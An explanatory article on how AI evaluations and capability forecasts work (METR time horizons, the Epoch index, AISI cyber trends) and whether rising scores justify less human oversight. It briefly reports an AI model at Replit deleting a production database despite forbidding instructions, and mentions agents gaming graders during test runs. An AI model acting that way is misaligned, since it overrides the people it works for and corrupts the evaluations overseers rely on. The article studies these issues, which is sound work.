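# Capability trends in AI evaluations and the need for human oversight

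## What do evaluations measure, and what counts as human oversight?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Companies run evaluations while they build a system, and governments and independent research groups run their own. Scores on many of these tests have risen for years, regularly enough that researchers use past results to project future ones. Some people now use these projections to argue that if AI systems keep getting better at their work, perhaps people can supervise them less closely. Judging that argument requires some terms from AI testing and from the study of how people supervise machines.

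### From a prompt to a score

A model is a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of data. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text. An agent is a model that also acts, using tools over many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as software systems that contain one or more models and take actions in some environment, such as fetching a web page or clicking a button. The software that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results is called a scaffold or harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and harness together.

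The guide illustrates the whole procedure with a task in which a piece of software has a security hole that lets people log in with an empty password field. The agent receives a written description of the fault, a copy of the code, and tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. It reads the login code, changes it, runs the tests, and tries again if something breaks. When it stops, it leaves a transcript, the full record of what it wrote and did, and an outcome, the final state of the code. The transcript can differ from the outcome, as when a booking agent finishes with the words "Your flight has been booked" but the airline's database holds no reservation.

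Graders, many of them small programs, then check the result. In the login example, two tests try to log in, one with an empty password and one with no password value, and both attempts must fail. Another check searches the security log for a record of the blocked attempt. Code-analysis tools search the new code for faults, and a second AI model marks its quality against a written rubric. The designer of the evaluation decides whether the code must pass every grader or reach a threshold on a weighted total. Anthropic notes that most real coding evaluations use only the tests and the rubric.

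An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single attempt is weak evidence of its ability. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the agent gamed the grader instead of doing the work, and the reviewers correct the scores where necessary. The agent's success rate on a task is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging these rates over many tasks gives an overall score.

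A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in the same way. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, uses real problem reports from popular Python projects, and a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Model scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. When the leading models all score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation.

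Forecasters therefore want a measure that stays useful longer than any one benchmark. METR pays skilled people to do its tasks and times them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists a 56-minute task in which the person writes a script to convert data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. METR uses such timings to estimate an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. The research group Epoch AI instead combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

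### Capability, reliability and propensity

An evaluation score measures how a system performed on a particular set of tasks, but most readers want to know its capability, meaning what it can do when someone sets it up well and prompts it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and distinguishes having an ability from showing it on a given occasion. A capable agent can fail because the instructions were unclear or the task was faulty. When a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic's engineers treat this as a likely sign that the task is broken.

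Reliability and propensity are two further properties, distinct from capability and from each other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks. Suppose that it finds the best allocation in three attempts out of four. It has the capability, but a manager who needs a good allocation three weeks running will get all three only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), which is a shortfall in reliability. Now suppose that the system also favours one gender or age group when assigning responsibility. Its allocations will be unfair or wasteful week after week, although it can produce the best one whenever gender and age play no part. This bias is a propensity, and it would appear more regularly if the system behaved more consistently.

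Reliability has several parts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure is dangerous:

- consistency, or doing the same thing on repeated runs;
- robustness, or holding up when conditions change, for instance when a user rewords the request;
- predictability, or giving confidence estimates that match actual success;
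- bounded severity, or keeping the damage small when something does go wrong.

Their measure of consistent outcomes is very different from a success rate. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and the staffing system, which succeeds three times in four, scores 0.25.

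Rabanser and colleagues also describe a real incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live production database, despite instructions that forbade it. They count the assistant among agents that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. An outsider cannot easily tell from a single incident whether the deletion was a random slip or reflected a tendency, which is one reason to measure reliability and propensity separately.

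Measuring propensity calls for different mathematics. The usual model of a test, which comes from psychology, makes the chance of success rise steadily with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability of the test taker, b the difficulty of the question, a the sharpness of the change from likely failure to likely success, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In this formula more ability never lowers the chance of success, but too much of a tendency, or propensity, can. If a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the middle option is worth most on average, at $15. An over-cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model propensity by multiplying a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only when the propensity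 lies within a band. When they prompted models from six families to lean one way or the other, estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) starts from the same premise, that a system's abilities and a task's demands are not enough to predict what the system will do.

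### What human oversight is

People use "human oversight" to mean anything from a surgeon's second look to a line in a company policy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has given somebody the job and trained them for it. One or more people monitor the system by comparing its behaviour with a standard, and intervene when the comparison reveals a risk. An intervention can range from correcting one output to redesigning the system.

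Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Assigning someone to monitor a system does not guarantee this. To monitor well, overseers must have the right information, notice the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action must still be available. Gaube and colleagues warn that when these conditions are missing, oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

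They also separate oversight by layer, so someone who never reviews individual cases can still be an overseer. With an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient oversees it in real time. A developer who monitors accuracy across many patients and retrains the tool if accuracy declines does what they call systemic oversight. A compliance officer who orders that retraining because of patient reports is enforcing rules and contracts.

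### What the overseer sees and can still change

The main forms of oversight differ in when the person looks. Imagine the login-repairing agent at work on a company's real code.

With per-action approval, a developer sees each command before it runs and can refuse it or, in some products, edit it. But the developer judges only one step at a time and may have to do so hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness, though Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. The company has now made a mode with fewer interruptions the default on its Team plan and most of its individual plans.

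Under live monitoring, the agent doesn't need approval before each action. The developer watches the actions as they happen and can pause, redirect or stop the agent, but steps already taken remain in effect unless the system can undo them. Users tend to move towards this form of oversight as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic figures showing that new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run on full automatic approval, while users with around 750 sessions let more than 40% do so. The experienced users also interrupt more often, at around 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

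A developer who reviews an agent's finished work sees the completed repair, perhaps with the transcript, and can reject it, correct it or send it back before customers use it. But this review comes too late to prevent side effects, such as the agent deleting a database while fixing the login page. The developer also has to inspect the outcome itself, because the agent's summary may be wrong.

Sampled audits come later still. An auditor reviews a selection of past cases and their records for errors or patterns. It is often too late to correct those cases, but the auditor can change how later ones are handled. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a governance committee can respond to problems by limiting the tool to certain groups of patients.

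People can also set limits before the agent starts, by deciding which files it may touch, which tools it may use and which actions always need a human decision. During the run, they may see nothing unless the agent reaches one of those limits. A limit that nobody revisits is arguably a technical safeguard and falls outside the Dagstuhl definition, which requires someone to monitor and intervene. It becomes part of oversight when a person examines what it blocked or let through and adjusts it for the next run.

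Products can combine these forms of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations.

An agent's capability alone does not determine how much human oversight it needs. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work, while a collaborator shares it and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback without taking over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. They run the same agent, with the same model and tools, through all five roles, and argue that developers choose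 the level of autonomy. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or safely let a less capable one run alone on a narrow job.

### The argument as a chain

The case for relaxing oversight as models improve has four steps:

1. Scores on evaluations rise, on a path steady enough to project.
2. Models can therefore do more of the tasks that people want to give them.
3. They do those tasks with fewer errors.
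4. People therefore need to watch them less.

The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long sequences of them. It recommends that developers relax approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, question what rising benchmark scores mean, because a benchmark result is an inference about capability that can change with the evaluator's assumptions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

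Success on tests may not carry over to real tasks. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that evaluations before release often fail to predict performance in the workplace. An agent that can attempt longer tasks may still fail at them, and Rabanser and colleagues deny that better capability automatically brings better reliability.

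Even if errors do become rarer, that may not justify having people watch less. The errors that remain may do more damage, because people hand more consequential work to agents they trust. An agent may also make no errors in the ordinary sense but competently pursue the wrong goal, a danger that the Singapore report's chapter on managing agents leaves aside. And if people approve nearly everything, they may catch so little that their watching was never worth much, whatever the error rate.

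## How is a trend in test results turned into a forecast?

To forecast AI capability, researchers need a scale that can compare models released years apart. They fit a line through the past values and extend it. The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, which METR staff introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on long software tasks mentioned above.

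### Timing people and testing agents

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are short tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, that take a person 30 seconds or less. Another 97 range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes about a minute, to projects of around 30 hours. The last seven are research-engineering problems, each fixed at eight hours. The very short tasks make it possible to plot a horizon for early models such as GPT-3, which fails every task that takes a person more than a minute.

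Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the longer tasks in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR paid them bonuses for success and for speed. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts only. One very slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks METR had no usable human time, so researchers estimated it.

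Each agent then attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six runs). Each run counts as a success or a failure. When a task is scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance, so an agent that completes most of an eight-hour problem usually gets no credit.

### The success curve

Agents succeed less often as human time rises. To summarise one agent's results, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

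P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human expert, and P(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task of that length. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is one half, because the bracket is zero when t equals h. The steepness, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length raises log2 t by one. The formula has the same shape as the one from psychological testing in the previous section, with human time in place of difficulty. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the agent's record of successes and failures most probable, with less weight on tasks that have many near-duplicates.

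Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the March 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives t = h × 2^(−1.386/β), and substituting the two horizons gives a β of about 0.7. With this β, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success. The odds are about four to one in favour at 15 minutes (an 80% chance), two to one in favour at 30 minutes (67%), even at one hour (50%), two to one against at two hours (33%) and four to one against at four hours (20%).

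The curve's two numbers are fitted to the agent's whole record, from three-second questions to 30-hour projects, so results on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. In a March note, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the record had improved. With no failures on these easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours. In the same note, METR tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

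The formula also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard one, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

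### From horizons to a doubling time

The next step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log2 h = a + d/T

In this equation, d is the release date in days, a is a constant and T is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a T of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

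METR's methods page explains why it fits an exponential curve, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An exponential fitted the 2019–2025 data far better than linear growth or a hyperbola. An S-curve that eventually levels off would look the same so far, but because the data show no sign of slowing, tiny changes in the results would greatly shift its estimated ceiling. This is a good reason to use an exponential as the default, but it gives little indication of when growth might slow. However, Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method does not force the points onto a line, since release dates play no part in calculating the horizons.

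The trend's slope is also more trustworthy than any single point on it. If METR picks unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon falls together and the slope barely changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

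In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1. According to METR, it has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them take eight hours or more, up from 14. People have completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other times are estimates. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both suites, partly because the oldest models kept their old scores. With the new suite, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024.

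Some of that speed-up comes from the change in tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This makes the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, and the new doubling time is within the old one's margin of error.

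### One projection, several doubling times

Time Horizon 1.1 gave Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, or about five hours and twenty minutes. To project from there, multiply by 2^(d/T), where d is now the number of days ahead. The doubling time from the March 2025 paper and the two shorter ones from the revised suite lead to very different answers:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | 50% horizon after one year | After two years |
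|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days (models since 2019) | 3.3 times | 18 hours | 58 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 17 times | 92 hours | 1,571 hours |

Forecasts from the seven-month trend and the 131-day trend differ by a factor of two after one year and by a factor of more than four after two years. At 40 hours a week, the two-year forecast is a week and a half of work on the seven-month trend and more than six weeks on the 131-day trend. The choice of which models to include affects the forecast as much as anything else in the calculation.

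The starting point is uncertain as well. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. For a forecast one year ahead, that uncertainty matters more than not knowing which of the first two rates is right. In March 2026, METR also fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did a similar calculation in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in January 2026. The leading horizon was then about five hours, and growth at the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the central guess to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. This is probably the most sensible way to use several doubling times at once, since it expresses their disagreement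 as a range.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even the slowest projection in the table ends above that limit, so the tasks cannot properly check any of the final values. METR last added a model to the chart in May 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues were still describing the measurement problem in November.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Long tasks take a lot of work to write and to time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this work by reusing scores from existing benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method.

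An ordinary benchmark separates models only for a short time. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-3 is much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither benchmark can show a trend from GPT-2 to o3. But some models in between have taken both an easy test and a harder one, and their results show how the two tests compare. With enough of these overlaps, a researcher can compare two models that have never taken the same test.

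Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, does this for students and questions. It estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues treat each AI model as a student and each whole benchmark as a single question:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

This is the testing formula from the previous section with different symbols. C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In an article for general readers, Ho and colleagues compare the capability score to a chess player's Elo rating and benchmarks to rated chess puzzles.

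The capability scale can still track progress after a test saturates, because harder tests can be added to it. WinoGrande anchors the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, a gap of only ten points. On an imaginary benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, it predicts 40% and 66%. The difference in capability is the same, but it is much easier to see on the harder test. When that test saturates too, a still harder one can replace it, provided that enough models have taken both.

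The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The units are arbitrary, and the published index rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

A single overall score leaves out a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models do better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores predict, and several do worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The method also uses average benchmark scores, whereas true item response theory uses answers to individual questions. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, it would count twice, even though no model had answered any new questions.

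#### Has progress sped up?

With a long series of results, researchers can check whether the pace of progress has changed. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the leading models' scores and used a computer to find the best meeting point. It fell in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast. In a later analysis of the index, Epoch AI also found an acceleration in April 2024, of 90%, and one of 40% in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Epoch AI links both accelerations to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to greater use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The dates fit only loosely, since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the break in the index.

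The evidence for an acceleration is decent but not conclusive. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further study. Growth in time horizons also sped up in 2024, which strengthens the evidence because time horizons come from a different set of tasks and a different calculation.

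Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say how large an improvement is without first choosing a scale. For example, Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² = 0.85), so linear growth in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The claim that progress is exponential therefore depends partly on measuring it in hours of human work. Forecasters can still extend either trend, but a steeper slope is not enough to support a claim that AI itself is improving twice as fast.

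Developers now have such indices of their own. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a measure called AECI had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge.

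### A second domain: cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the time-horizon method to computer security. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for instance by working out what a compiled program does or breaking into a website. Human experts have completed just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and experts estimated the times for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

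AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, a figure that also appears, for "some areas", in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The revision raises estimated yearly growth from just under threefold to nearly sixfold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons on software tasks over a similar period. The agreement is encouraging, though the two groups test many of the same models and the skills overlap.

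Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted. It is hard to tell by how much, because only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If AISI removed the token limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but the published horizons therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

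AISI says the exponential curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It also says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes holds only under the token limit and for tasks that resemble those in AISI's own suite. Most people who want a forecast care about other tasks, to which this result may not apply.

### From a score to a named task

Suppose that, in November 2025, a software company wanted to know whether an agent could rebuild its login system, a job of about eight hours, a year later. The projections above put the 50% horizon at 18 hours under the seven-month trend and 37 hours under the 131-day trend. If the success curve keeps the steepness it had for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the odds of success are roughly the 50% horizon divided by the length of the job. That gives a chance of success of about 69% on the slower trend and 82% on the faster one.

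The forecast also depends on whose working time the eight hours measures. METR's timings come from people who are new to the code, while a company would naturally ask its own engineers. Kwa and colleagues compared the two on a few real repairs to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would predict. If the company's own engineer would need eight hours, the job may be a 40-hour task on METR's scale, even at the low end of that range. The chance of success then falls to about 31% on the slower trend and 48% on the faster one. In this example, the choice of whose working time to use matters more than the choice of doubling time.

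The task must also resemble those in the suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, according to Thomas Kwa's note for METR on the method's limits (2026). A horizon in hours also means little for tasks where the time humans take is a poor guide to whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite work that found this for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

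Even within software, real work is messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points beyond what a task's length would predict. The average task had about three such features and none had more than eight, whereas "write a good research paper" would have between 9 and 15. But success on tasks under an hour rose equally fast, by 40 percentage points, in the messier and cleaner halves of the suite, so the rate of progress may carry over to messy work better than the horizon does. The difference in horizon length can still be very large. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons derived from ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for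 its own internal work.

A 69% chance of success on tasks of a given length is also an average, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. An agent would probably succeed at the company's login system almost every time or fail almost every time, and a few trial runs on the actual job would be more informative than the curve.

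A forecast that an AI will succeed at a task does not settle whether to delegate it. Kwa warns that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean every task shorter than X should be delegated, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to resolve.

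These assumptions become harder to defend as the forecast extends further ahead. A projected three-year horizon could mean that the agent can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or with none. METR's suite has no tasks that involve working back and forth with a person, so Kwa says neither interpretation is the right one. The shape of the curve also matters more in longer forecasts. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. Kwa notes that in one well-known model of this kind, from the AI Futures project, changing the assumed speed-up can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer to anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

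## How well do such forecasts hold, on tests and in real work?

Forecasters who extend these trends have tended to guess too low, at least for software tests. In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast for the leading 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra called it much too conservative. METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was more than half the growth Cotra had expected for the whole year.

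The 12-hour figure is weak evidence by itself, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The old seven-month trend would have predicted a little under seven hours for a model released then, which is within that range. Cotra put more weight on individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Elsewhere, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person many weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than most people expected. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

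The UK's AI Security Institute also shortened its estimated doubling time for cyber tasks, from eight months to 4.7. In both cases, the forecasters correctly assumed that growth would continue but underestimated its speed.

### The 16-hour ceiling

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks on which the agent fails about half the time. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, its success curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the tasks used for the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. In May, when Claude Mythos Preview became the last model on the old chart, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

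The suite could give only a rough estimate for Opus 4.6. The upper end of the interval is more than twelve times the lower end, compared with about four times for Opus 4.5. A factor of twelve is more than three and a half doublings, or 11 to 16 months of progress at the two faster rates METR had estimated. METR therefore could not tell whether Opus 4.6 was roughly on trend or a year ahead of it.

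The January forecast is hard to check because its median was 24 hours, which is in the range where METR had stopped trusting its own measurements.

### Longer tasks and open-ended ones

METR tried to get past the ceiling with its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR added tasks to the suite that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

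A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the 131-day and 89-day rates from the January suite and means tenfold growth a year. At that rate, the leading horizon would grow from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to about 65 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. That forecast was probably too low, while the March guess of over 100 hours may be too high.

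Another check gives a higher figure. Naam cites an estimate, converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that puts the time horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours at the stricter 80% success rate. If the 50% horizon is about four times as long, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would already have been above 100 hours. The two calculations give different horizons, and both rest on extrapolation, but the January median is too low by either one.

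The results were much weaker where the work needed judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But a design can presumably meet a minimum standard without METR's staff wanting to use it.

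One likely reason for the difference is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. In coding and mathematics, a program can check the answer, and the developer can repeat the exercise millions of times. When a model chooses a research direction, nobody may know for months whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised the models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations.

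### How much of the trend comes from the measuring

The chart depends on human timings, which are less certain than a single number per task suggests. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks in the January suite and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 treated the human timings as uncertain. METR counts only successful human attempts, but when a person gives up on a task after ten hours, that is evidence that the task is longer than the successful attempts imply. Including failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, and adding the uncertainty in the timings widens the confidence intervals by 14%, but the doubling time barely changes.

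A more serious possibility, still untested, is that METR used stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. If it is true, the times for the long tasks are too short relative to those for the easy ones, and horizons actually grew faster than the chart suggests.

The reanalysis therefore supports forecasts of growth, such as "horizons will be eight times as long in a year", more than forecasts of absolute length, such as "the horizon will be 40 hours". But a company deciding whether to let an agent work alone needs a forecast of absolute length.

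In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public record could not support such a forecast. Costa collected evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, intending to relate capability to training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Only seven of the systems had both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all of those from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run, had compute estimates, but METR had measured none of them.

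This gap limits how forecasters can use a trend line. They can extend the horizon by date, assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue. But if spending on compute slowed, or a government capped it, they could tell little from the public data about how far the horizon would fall behind the trend.

Costa also examined what happens when a benchmark gets a new version. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models on its original chart, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older ones. Using seven models with a score on both suites, Costa fitted a line between the old and new horizons on a logarithmic scale:

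log2(new horizon) = α + 1.206 × log2(old horizon)

The slope would be 1 if the change of suite had made every horizon longer or shorter by the same percentage. With a slope of 1.206, a model whose horizon was twice another's on the old suite has one 2.3 times as long on the new suite. Every doubling time is also divided by 1.206, so 109 days becomes 90, which is almost exactly the change METR found for models since 2024. The 95% interval for the slope, 1.02 to 1.39, only just excludes 1, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 shared models to detect a distortion of 10%. The November suite changes the test again, so the move from 131 days to 3.6 months is not a clean measurement of acceleration.

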